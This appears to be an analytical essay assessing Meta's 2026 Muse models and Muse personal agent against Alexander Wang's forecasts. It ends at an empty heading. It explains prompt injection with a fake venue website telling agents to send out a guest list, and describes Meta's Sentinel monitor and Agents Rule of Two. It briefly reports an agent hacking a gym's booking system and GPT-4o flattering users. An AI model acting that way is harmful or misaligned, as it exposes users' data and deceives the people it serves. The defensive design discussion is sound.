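The proof of the Riemann hypothesis prompted Wang to write about superintelligence in the usual sense. On Sunday 22 November 2026 he published a post on X, titled "Superintelligence is Arriving" according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports that he described AI that could surpass the top humans in science, problem-solving and technology. He also wrote that building an atomic bomb was "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis, though he had not mentioned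 the bomb in his account of Los Alamos in February.

Wang thought AI models were "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes a passage in which he found it equally hard to imagine control over AI "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence this way, so "1000x" is best read as "vastly".

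He criticised "lazy thinking" in the industry that treats superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Sunil, 2026) quotes his hope for a future in which "all humans have greater agency and empowerment". He thought this was possible but would probably require the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its "default path".

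Wang was vague about what those actions would be. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, responded that elected officials should do everything possible to stop the labs from handing control to machines. Wang replied that "this path is not inevitable". He cited two examples of what leaders could do: Meta's decision to delay a Muse model and Zuckerberg's call for labs to devote most of their computing power to customers. Meta had already taken both steps, so we can't tell from them what the rest of the change would look like. Zuckerberg had also rejected a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a global slowdown, and had argued in Meta's essay that delaying American models by even a month could be risky.

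The post and the February speech share the aim of AI that gives people more power over their own lives. Wang's worries were not entirely new, either. He had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025, and the day before the keynote he told Sunak that the era of recursive self-improvement had begun. He probably already had some of these concerns in New Delhi and left them out of a speech meant to win partners for Meta. The proof may have made them feel more urgent.

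Wang's February and November positions are harder to reconcile on how to reach that aim. In February he asked people to trust Meta because competition would punish irresponsible companies. In November he wanted the whole industry to change course, which suggests that competition had not been enough.

The phrase "personal superintelligence" is also problematic. If humanity cannot control AI that is vastly more capable than people in every field, an individual user could not control a personal version either, and it would hardly be "an extension of you". Wang could avoid the contradiction by keeping personal AI well below that level, but then it would not be superintelligence in the sense he used in November. Zuckerberg would have many superintelligences keep one another in check. That might stop any one of them from taking over, but it would not by itself give people control over any of them.

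## Did the promised models arrive, and how good are they?

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's lab, on 8 April 2026, 48 days after the speech. Wang had promised one "in the next couple of months", so it arrived on time. From July to November, Meta released at least one new model or update every month.

Wang had also said that the first models "will be good" and that he thought Meta would be "pushing the frontier" as the year went on. Whether he was right depends on what rivals offered at the same time, because competing models can improve considerably within months.

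| Released in 2026 | Model | Main purpose | Where people can use it | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Reasoning about text and images | Meta AI app and website | No |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Using tools and computers, coding | Meta AI, API | No |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Office work, coding | Muse Code | Not at first |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Longer tasks, coding | Muse Code, API | No |
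| Before mid-October | Muse Glimmer | Small model for agents | Download | Yes |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Personal and professional agents | Muse Code; API for Muse Wonder | No |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Coding and agents | Download, other companies' APIs | Yes |
| 9 November | Muse Ember | Cheap, repetitive agent work | Muse Code, API | No |

An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software use a model without having a copy of it. Muse Code is Meta's tool for programmers.

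Meta also launched Muse Image, which generates pictures, and introduced Muse Video in the same week it published *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. The comparisons below cover only models that answer in text, so they exclude both.

### Muse Spark and the scaling ladder

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) calls Muse Spark a "natively multimodal reasoning model", meaning that Meta built it from the start to handle images as well as text, and that it works through intermediate steps before answering. In one demonstration, a user gives it a picture of a coffee machine and asks for an interactive guide to making a latte. The model has to recognise the parts, find them in the picture and write a web page that highlights each one. In another, somebody with high cholesterol asks which foods in a picture to eat. This is close to the diet advice Wang described in New Delhi. Meta worked with more than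 1,000 physicians on the training data for health questions.

Muse Spark can also run several agents on one problem at the same time, in what Meta calls Contemplating mode. Four agents that each reason for one minute use about as much computing power as one agent that reasons for four, but the user waits little more than a minute. Meta reported that Muse Spark scored 58% in this mode on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and said this made it competitive with the most thorough modes of Google's and OpenAI's models.

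Meta described Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder". Each generation is meant to confirm that Meta's methods work before the company trains a larger model (Fortune, 2026). Meta relied partly on a scaling law, a formula that relates the computing power used in training to a model's performance. Researchers fit the formula to a series of small models and use it to estimate how a large one will perform. Using this method, Meta found that its new approach could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power.

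Meta found similarly steady gains from reinforcement learning. It measured how often the model solved a training problem in one attempt and how often it did so at least once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning can raise the first figure by making a model repeat the approaches it already uses most, in which case the second may not rise. In Meta's charts both rose, and so did accuracy on problems the model had not seen in training.

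The growth was predictable but logarithmic, so each equal gain took more training than the last. For example, if going from 1,000 to 2,000 training steps adds three points, the next three points take another 2,000 steps, and the three after that take 4,000.

Meta also needed the model to be cheap enough to run for billions of users, so during training it rewarded correct answers but penalised long reasoning. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems with much less text, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again.

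The best outside evidence of Muse Spark's quality is *Muse Spark* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on models from all the major developers and combines the results in an Intelligence Index. The model scored 52, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Meta admitted that it still had gaps in coding and in long tasks that an agent carries out by itself. Those gaps are a real weakness in an AI meant to do things like organise parties, but a first model that only three others beat was good by any ordinary standard, so Wang's second forecast also came true.

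### Catching up, July to September

Artificial Analysis makes its index harder as models improve, so an unchanged model's score can fall, and scores from different months are often not comparable. For example, Muse Spark's score fell from 52 in April to 43 by July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the three models ahead of Muse Spark in April, scored 30 on the index in use at the end of September.

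Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51, eight points above the July version and nine below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Zuckerberg was partly aiming for a low price. Fortune (2026) quotes him promising "strong agentic and multimodal models at very low cost", but notes that Meta did not compare the model with its rivals' newest releases. Muse Spark 1.1 trailed those releases on a public coding leaderboard.

*Meta Sparks A Price War* gives more favourable results, placing Muse Spark 1.1 first on two tests of tool use, MCP Atlas and JobBench. Scale AI publishes MCP Atlas, and Meta owns 49% of Scale, so that result would be more convincing if somebody else had run the test. Meta charged developers $1.25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $4.25 per million output tokens. At first it offered the API only in the United States, which was little use to the Indian companies Wang had courted, although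 the model was free in the Meta AI app.

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports that the model got better at office work and cut the gap to the leader, Claude Opus 5, to seven points (54 against 61). Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) says the company trained the model to ask questions when instructions were ambiguous, keep track of several tasks in one conversation and admit when it was stuck.

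Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reported that Meta had reached the frontier. The model's public version scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol. A version that reasoned for longer scored 62, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, but it was available only to partners while Meta finished safety tests.

That position soon became harder to hold. Two days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index with more complex tasks and more private tests, which developers cannot tune their models to in advance. By 30 September, rivals also had newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) listed the two as tied at 53.

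### Is Muse Wonder the best model for agents?

Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta claims "state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional agentic tasks", helped by features called Active Memory and Active Focus. The models accept text, images, audio and video, but answer only in text. Meta planned to put Muse Wonder into the Muse agent soon afterwards, starting with paying subscribers.

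Some of the results support the claim. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) uses Meta's model card to compare Muse Wonder Full with OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. On a test of legal work, where a document passes only if it meets every requirement, Muse Wonder Full passed 13.1% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra came second with 8.6%. Muse Wonder Full had a clear lead, but about seven in eight of its documents would still have needed correction.

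Muse Wonder Full also led SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, with 57.5% against 46.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. But according to the model card, the comparison was not controlled because the models ran with different software around them, and Meta may not have chosen the best prompts and tools for its rivals' models.

Riley reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Meta's model in other agent tests, which involved operating a computer and rebuilding a complete program from scratch (70.5% against 59%). Meta's claim is too broad, because a personal agent that books venues and fills in forms has to operate a computer.

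Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Elo ratings for AA-Briefcase, in which agents work through simulated office projects with thousands of files. Muse Wonder scored 1659, ahead of Google's new model at 1609 but behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had scored 1812. On the usual Elo scale, that 153-point lead means Claude Sonnet 5.5 would win about 70% of direct comparisons with Muse Wonder.

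The claim about personal tasks is harder to check. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists tests of law, medicine, coding and office work, but none that obviously resembles planning a party. Meta's own "Personal Superintelligence Index" combines personal and office tasks. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) reports that Muse Ember scores 46.8 on it, about ten points more than two small rivals. Meta describes the index as internal, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

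### Tasks outside the training

A personal agent will get requests that its developers never thought of. After pre-training, developers usually train a model further on selected kinds of task, and it can become very good at those without improving much at others. "Benchmaxxing" is the industry's word for tuning a model to popular tests in this way. Critics had accused Meta of something similar with Llama 4, but Meta denied it.

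Meta therefore tested how well Muse Wonder Full's abilities carried over to tasks it had not targeted in this later training. It ran that model and Muse Spark 1.3 with different amounts of reasoning, then plotted their scores on the targeted tasks against their scores on the others. When the two models scored equally on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full scored higher on the others. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model, meaning the model before the later training.

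This explanation is plausible, since a model that has learned more in pre-training has more to draw on when a task is new. But Meta chose both sets of tasks, and the two models probably differ in more than their base. The comparison also doesn't show how rivals' models perform, and they may handle unfamiliar tasks even better.

Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 5 of its index, which offers a partial check. It weights office work, coding, science and general questions equally, and 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers. Muse Wonder Full had scored 56 on the earlier version, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5. On the new version, Opus 5.5 again scored 58, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first five places, and Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50. Muse Wonder Full can therefore have scored no more than 50, at least eight points behind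 Opus 5.5.

It would be unfair to conclude that Meta had tuned its model to the old tests, because the best Chinese model also slipped, and Gemini 4 Argon, which had tied with GPT-6 Astra in September, was now seven points behind it. Muse Wonder Full may instead be weaker at the scientific problems that make up a quarter of the new index. Still, the result does not suggest that it handles new tests better than its rivals.

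### Was Meta "pushing the frontier"?

| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Index score | Leading rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 (all higher) |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 (60), GPT-5.6 Sol (59) |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 (61), Claude Fable 5 (60) |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 (62 in preview) | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 (both higher) |
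| Mid-October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |
| Early November | Muse Wonder | 44 | Gemini 4 Carbon (59), Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |

The index kept changing, so each row shows only how Meta compared with its rivals at that time. The fall from 56 to 44 also involves two different models.

In mid-October, informed observers could reasonably have said that Wang was right. Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, judged in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that on traditional benchmarks the Muse Wonder models were behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and similar to the best models from OpenAI and Google.

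That judgement did not last long. By 18 November, Gemini 4 Neon had 61 points and was only third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Muse Wonder was 17 points behind Neon, and Muse Wonder Full was at least 11 behind. Wang wrote about superintelligence a few days later, and the Hindustan Times headline, *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* (2026), was accurate about overall ability.

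Meta's large models aren't especially cheap, either. Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task in the index, while GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 and scores 11 points higher.

Meta did better with a small model. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.14 a task, about a third of the cost. No other model with the same score or a higher one cost less, so Meta did push the frontier on price. Meta designed the model for jobs that agents repeat all day, such as extracting information from documents. Its main weakness is factual knowledge. It answered only 21.1% of the questions on a factual knowledge test correctly, but it declined to answer 64%, so it seldom made things up.

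Wang's third forecast was partly right. Meta briefly came close to the best models overall and led on a few demanding tasks, such as legal work. It also led a test of reading long documents, with 33%, until Google caught up in November. But no Muse model topped the overall index on its release, and by late November Meta had fallen further behind the leaders. The forecast therefore fell short if "pushing the frontier" meant building the most capable model. Meta may have a better unreleased model, since it had delayed one Muse model, but Wang's forecast can only be judged on what others have been able to test.

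### From Llama to Muse Spark Open

With Muse Spark, Meta also stopped giving away its main language models. Artificial Analysis called the model the company's first release without open weights. Many developers had built projects on Llama, and *Life After Llama* described the change as "a significant loss for the developer community".

In New Delhi, Wang praised Meta's open-source speech models but did not promise that the new models would be open source. On the day Muse Spark came out, Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

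He kept at least part of that promise. Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters. On 15 October it released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion, about 5%, for each token. That makes it faster to run, though the computer still has to store all the parameters. Meta says two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold them. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 816 of the 1,024 gigabytes.

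Lambert agrees that Muse Spark Open is the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", but the best Chinese ones are stronger. *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives it 39 points on the index then in use, against 45 for GLM 5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3. It costs $0.84 a task, while each of the other two costs about $2. Meta also had newer models. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which would put it behind both Muse Spark 1.3 and the Muse Wonder models that Meta had released three days earlier.

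Muse Spark Open has open weights, but its licence is more restrictive than an open-source licence, which normally lets anyone use and change software for any purpose. It forbids certain uses and requires products built on the model to display "Built with Muse". Companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta. The terms also apply to the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers may train other models on those outputs. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

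Meta's policy is now to keep its best models to itself and release some older or smaller ones with conditions. That may be enough for a small Indian company, which, with the right hardware, can download, adapt and run Muse Spark Open without sending customers' data to Meta. A large Indian bank could use the model for internal research, but it would probably have to negotiate with Meta before building a product on it.

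## How does an AI that knows your goals work in practice?

Meta launched the Muse agent on 8 September 2026, less than seven months after Wang's speech. It is Meta's closest product to the AI he described, and the company's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls it "a first step" towards personal superintelligence. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) says that it looks like a text conversation, but takes more initiative than an ordinary chatbot and works on tasks for longer. Users can give their agent a name and an avatar and, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, adjust how much initiative it takes.

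People can use Muse through its own app, its website or WhatsApp. Meta first offered it only to adults in the United States, SecurityWeek reported in *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*. Meta expected most people to stay on the free version, but heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month. *I tried Meta Muse for a week* (Radochia, 2026) puts these plans at 500 million and 3 billion tokens a week, respectively.

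### From a goal to an action

The user tells Muse about a task or a goal. For a large goal, Muse helps the user make a plan, including how to divide their time and money, and then starts the work. It can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate. Meta's examples include selling a car for a better price and adjusting a training plan when other parts of someone's life change.

The language model inside an agent can only produce output such as text, so it needs other software to act. The model writes a command, such as to open a page or click a button, and the software carries it out. The software then returns the result, often as text or a screenshot, and the model chooses its next command. Eli Tan of the New York Times watched Muse do this in a small browser window, where it moved around websites "like a human with a mouse and cursor". The Week's *Muse* (2026), a digest of press reviews,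 quotes his account.

Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. It contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval, for example before sending an email or buying something. This matters for the kind of help Wang promised, because a user can't easily go fishing if the agent stops whenever it has to wait two hours for a restaurant to reply.

Muse can do little of this without access to the user's accounts. At the launch, Zuckerberg stressed that users choose which apps to connect and can disconnect them at any time (The National, 2026). Users can also limit what Muse does in each app, for example by letting it read email but not send it. That is safer, but they then have to send every invitation themselves.

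### A separate computer and a second agent

SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) describes the product as a bet that if agents are simple and trustworthy, more people will adopt them. Meta's main security measure is to give each user a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that stays separate from others on the same hardware. The machine runs in Meta's cloud and holds the agent, its browser, the user's data and the credentials for connected services. Other users' agents cannot access it.

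The separation protects users from one another more than from Meta. When it launched Muse, Meta announced a "Confidential VM" for later in the year, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". The standard version evidently does not offer that protection.

A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine, but the system keeps it separate from Muse. Nothing Muse does can reach the internet unless Sentinel approves it, and Sentinel asks the user for permission when necessary. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that Sentinel stops Muse whenever it tries to transfer money, complete a purchase or send an email.

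The second agent is useful because other people can trick the first. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email that an agent will read. A fake venue's website might include a line telling AI agents to send their guest list to a certain address. A language model receives its user's request and the web page as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instructions. Meta lists leaks of private data and unwanted actions among the possible results. If the fake venue tricks Muse, Sentinel may still stop the guest list from leaving the machine.

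Meta's guideline for this problem is called the Agents Rule of Two. In one session, an agent may do up to two of the following without supervision: read material from untrusted sources, access private data, and change things or communicate with the outside world. If it needs to do all three, a person should supervise it. Wang's example of organising an event requires all three, because the agent has to read venues' websites, use the guest list and send messages, so under Meta's rule an agent should not yet do it entirely alone.

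Asking for approval prevents mistakes only if the user reads the requests carefully. Somebody who has agreed to 15 harmless requests in an afternoon may agree to the next one without reading it. Asking less often makes each request more noticeable, but lets more mistakes through. Muse also keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, which helps a careful user find mistakes, though perhaps after it has already acted, such as by sending the invitations.

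Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. Mathrubhumi reports that the system gives the agent tokens in place of the real credentials. For payments, Muse can use Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a card number that works only once, so the shop never receives the user's real number and a thief who breaks into the shop's records can't steal it.

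The single-use card doesn't prevent Muse from buying the wrong thing. Link also offers purchase protection, which covers lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. That could help with a broken vase, but Meta's description doesn't mention a deposit on a room booked for the wrong night.

### What the agent remembers

A language model doesn't normally remember its users. Its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, and it can use only what it learned in training and the text in its input. An agent that seems to remember a user therefore has to store information separately and add the relevant parts to the model's input.

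Suppose a user mentions that her friend Priya is allergic to peanuts and works on Friday evenings. The system might save these facts as two short notes. Months later, when the user asks for help planning a dinner with Priya, it has to find them. One common method converts every note into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts the new request in the same way and retrieves the notes whose numbers are closest. A request to plan a menu would probably retrieve the note about the allergy, but it might miss the one about Priya's work schedule, and the agent could then schedule the dinner for a Friday.

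Designers also have to decide how much to save. Short notes are easy to search but leave out details, while complete conversations keep the details but are slow to search and full of irrelevant material. Microsoft's *Memora*, a memory system for agents that work over long periods, tries to avoid this choice by using a lighter index for search, so the stored memories can be long and detailed, such as the full timeline of a project. Microsoft reports that Memora achieved the best results so far on standard benchmarks of long conversations.

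Benchmarks of this kind usually test whether a system can find facts in a long record of conversations when asked about them. A personal agent has a harder job, because the user may not know that there is anything to ask. For example, someone planning a menu may have forgotten that a friend has an allergy.

Meta calls this ability Active Memory. When it introduced the Muse Wonder models in October, it defined the term as carrying important context about a user from one conversation to another and retrieving the details that matter for the current task. One of its demonstrations was a wedding seating chart. This is a good test because seating can depend on details that are not in the guest list, such as two cousins no longer speaking, which the bride may have mentioned in an earlier conversation.

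Memories can also go out of date. Bulteel's *Guide to designing, testing, and evaluating memory in AI agents* distinguishes stable facts, such as someone's working hours, from temporary ones, such as a busy week. Bulteel's company makes a scheduling assistant, and its developers found they had to let some memories fade.

A fact's age alone is a poor guide to whether an agent should forget it. Priya's allergy may still be dangerous three years after the user mentioned it, while her address from last month is useless if she has moved. A careful agent would record when and where it learned each fact, and check the ones that would do the most harm if they were wrong. But each check takes some of the time the agent is supposed to save.

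Users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned, but that may not remove every trace. If Muse has already put Priya's old address into a guest list, the list could still contain it. An agent with access to the user's inbox might also find the address in an old email and save it again.

Social Media Today reports that Muse also connects to users' Facebook and Instagram profiles for extra context. Meta says Muse can turn a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Reece Rogers of Wired was impressed by how Muse used the web but came to feel that each interaction was "a guise for me to upload more data about myself". Better design would struggle to remove his discomfort, because an agent that had less data about him would also be worse at predicting what he wanted.

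### Persistence

The agent has to remember the cousins' quarrel, but it also has to keep looking if the first venue is full. Meta uses the term Active Focus for the ability to keep working towards a difficult goal by trying other approaches, getting past obstacles and adapting to new information. The definition also includes asking for clarification and checking with the user before important actions.

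Meta tests focus with FocusBench and sustained work with SWE-Marathon, the test of long software projects on which Muse Wonder Full did well. Success at programming may not carry over fully to organising events. A programmer's agent can usually run its code, see an error and try again before anyone else is affected. If an agent organising an event sends 20 people the wrong date, it can send a correction, but some may already have booked trains.

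Persistence can also be harmful, as it was when the Australian user's agent hacked a gym's booking system. An agent needs to recognise that a slow website is a problem to work around, while a full class or a locked account is usually a reason to stop. Sentinel may not help much with this distinction if each request to the gym's website looks normal.

### Organising Wang's event

Suppose a user asks an agent for help with an event like the one Wang described: "Organise a dinner for Mum's 60th birthday in June, about 20 people, no more than $1,500." The request leaves out most of what the agent needs to know.

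| Step | What the agent must know | Permission it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a plan | The budget, the kind of evening her mother would enjoy, whether it is a surprise | None beyond the conversation | It plans a loud party for somebody who hates them |
| Choose a date | The birthday, the family's commitments | Read the calendar | It misses a cousin's exam that is only in a group chat |
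| Find a venue | Location, diets, wheelchair access | Use the browser, contact venues | It relies on an old price or opening time |
| Pay the deposit | The agreed price and cancellation terms | Approval to pay, a one-time card | It books the right room for the wrong night |
| List the guests | Who is close to her mother, who has fallen out | Read contacts and past messages | It includes an uncle's former wife |
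| Send the invitations | Current addresses, the final details | Approval to send email | It copies in her mother and ruins the surprise |
| Follow up | Who has replied, when the venue needs numbers | Read replies, send reminders | It counts "I'll try to come" as a yes |

An agent can help most at the start by asking a few good questions. Asking whether the party is a surprise, for example, can prevent the worst mistake in the table. But answering 25 questions could be as much work for the user as organising the dinner herself. Memory can reduce the number of questions, since the agent may already know that her mother uses a wheelchair or that one of the guests is vegetarian.

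Muse seems able to contact venues. Tan had it call his dental insurer, and it gave his member ID, answered a security question, waited on hold and then passed him to a representative. Calling a restaurant to ask about a table for 20 is probably easier, since restaurants want the booking and don't usually ask security questions.

Paying the deposit is the first step where a mistake costs money. Muse asks for approval before it pays, and the user should be able to catch a wrong date if the request shows it. A request with only the restaurant's name and an amount would be much less useful. Likewise, if the agent asks whether it may "send the email to 20 guests", the user needs to see the text of the invitation and the list of recipients.

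Meta's launch statement for Muse gives a similar example, in which Muse suggests a menu for a dinner party and remembers the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. This task is slightly easier than Wang's because a dinner at home doesn't need a venue or a deposit.

Small error rates add up over a long task, so an agent that is nearly always right about one email can still be unreliable at organising the dinner. If the dinner takes 30 actions and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete all 30 without a mistake about 74% of the time. At 95% per action, the figure falls to about 21%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, so it is too pessimistic for an agent that checks its work and asks for approval.

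### What happened when people tried it

The News International's *Meta's Muse AI took over real life tasks, here's where it failed* (2026) summarises the experience of an early tester who gave Muse a task very similar to Wang's. The tester, a writer, asked it to organise a children's birthday party at a trampoline park, and Muse failed because the task depended too much on human judgement.

The same writer's other results suggest, more specifically, that Muse is better at sorting through information than at completing forms, payments and bookings. It sorted a messy inbox into a daily digest and found an unused subscription on the writer's credit card statements. It also looked at heart-rate data from Apple Health and recommended better sleep, which was sensible but not very helpful. But a Google login stopped it from completing a school form, and a payment page timed out when it tried to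 renew a Girl Scouts membership. It collected the writer's date of birth and part of a Social Security number to book a medical check-up, then got stuck when it had to verify the insurance.

In these cases, Muse did well when it only had to read and sort information it already had, and badly when it had to use another organisation's website. Greater intelligence might not solve that problem, because many websites use logins and verification steps partly to keep automated programs out, and their owners may have no reason to make an exception for Meta's. Dave Lee, another reviewer quoted by The Week, similarly says that agents are only as good as the services they can use.

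Muse also failed to follow a Girl Scouts discussion because it was on WhatsApp. Users can message Muse there, but it couldn't read the writer's other chats. This protects the privacy of the other parents, who had not agreed to let an AI read their messages. It also seriously limits Muse as an event planner, because many families and clubs use WhatsApp groups to decide who is coming and who will bring food.

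Radochia, who tested Muse for a week for Android Authority, had a much better experience. He collects old electronics and asked it to search eBay twice a day. Its first list included items in poor condition and some he didn't want. He told it to look only for items new in their boxes or in excellent condition, put the newest listings first and leave out auctions without a fixed price. After that, he said, it "worked perfectly."

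He estimated that the same search used to take him 30 minutes a night, or three and a half hours a week if he did it every night. Explaining his preferences took one correction, so the agent clearly saved him more time than he spent instructing it. Muse also found an important email he had missed and tracked his correspondence with public relations agencies. All of this used about 6% of his free weekly allowance each day. He thought the $20 plan was good value but couldn't imagine needing the $100 one.

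Other reviewers were also positive. Tan called Muse "the most useful AI app I have ever used" and had it order groceries and manage his fantasy football teams, among dozens of other tasks. To do this, he gave it access to his bank accounts, Gmail and several other services. *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (Bell, 2026) found that it took very little time to learn. In Tom's Guide's *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts*, the writer could not believe how well it had handled everything. According to AInauten's *Meta’s Muse AI works and creeps me out*, The Verge's reviewer found that shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked but, as the title shows, had reservations.

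These reviews are good evidence that Muse is useful to some people, but they aren't enough to estimate a success rate. Each reviewer chose different tasks and usually tried them once, within about a month of the launch. The reviewers also knew a lot about technology, and Radochia knew exactly what he wanted from eBay. In a fairer test, many ordinary users would give the agent the same 50 errands, several times each, and researchers would record how often it finished without help and how long users spent on instructions and corrections.

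On this evidence, Muse can do much of what Wang described, especially finding information, watching for changes and keeping track of messages. It is less certain that it can organise the whole event. A patient user could probably get a venue list, a draft invitation and a record of replies from it, then step in when a website required a login.

### What glasses would add

Muse learns about its user mainly from conversations and connected accounts, so it misses most of what happens away from a screen. Zuckerberg suggested in his 2025 letter that glasses could fill some of that gap. At the launch, Meta said Muse was "coming soon" to its AI glasses. The Week also mentions Charm, an always-on, palm-sized pendant with Muse inside.

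*From Sight to Insight* (Dong, 2025) describes an ideal assistant as one that observes what people do, understands what they enjoy and provides what they need. Dong is a researcher at Meta's Reality Labs, though the talk gives her own views. Existing services rely on digital traces, both active ones, such as emails and posts, and passive ones, such as the websites people visit and the music they play. A device with a camera could also record the restaurant where the user's mother laughed all evening, even if nobody wrote about it.

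For the birthday dinner, glasses might capture text from a handwritten address book or a guest's remark that she has stopped eating meat. But the guest might have been joking, or the remark might have come from a television in the next room, so an assistant that saves everything it picks up will save some false information.

Something similar has already happened with Bee, another company's $50 wristband that listens to conversations and turns them into memories. Al-Sibai's *New AI Gadget Records Your Entire Life and Then Lies to You* describes how Victoria Song of The Verge wore it for a month and found some of the results so wrong that she called them "fanfiction" about her life. Bee was a cheap device from 2025, and newer models may make fewer such errors. But errors would matter more in an agent like Muse, which can act on a false memory by ordering the wrong food or inviting the wrong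 person.

Glasses also record people who have not chosen to use them. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a camera and microphones, and a small light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video. Someone across the room may not notice the light, and a bystander who does notice it still can't tell what an AI will infer from the picture or how long it will keep that information.

What Meta keeps from such recordings depends on the device and its settings. For its Quest virtual-reality headset, Meta says that if a user has turned on storage, it keeps voice recordings even when the user started the assistant by accident. Trained staff review some of them, with the pitch of the voices changed. People mostly wear the headset at home, but they wear glasses in offices, in schools and at other people's dinners, so an accidental recording from glasses is more likely to include somebody who never agreed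 to any settings.

Muse raises a milder version of this problem even without glasses. To plan the birthday dinner well, it has to store information about Priya's allergy, the cousins' quarrel and the uncle's divorce. The user can read the record of what Muse has done, disconnect her email or tell Muse to forget something. Her guests have no such controls, and most will not know that Muse has information about them.

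## Is personal superintelligence the opposite of getting people hooked on screens?

Wang answered people who think Meta wants them "hooked" by saying that personal superintelligence is "the opposite". He seems to have reasoned that their worry is misplaced because it is about passive, compulsive use, while the new product exists to help people lead active lives.

This doesn't follow, because people were worried about what Meta's products would do to them, and Wang replied by saying what one product is for. A company may also train and measure a product on something that matches neither its purpose nor its effects. Suppose a fitness app is meant to make people fitter, but its developers judge their work by how many minutes people keep it open. They will probably add a feed of workout videos, and some users will watch the videos instead of exercising, even though nobody at the company wanted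 that.

AI developers have already made this kind of mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wanted a helpful assistant, but it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward in training, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a useful one.

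### The trial in Los Angeles

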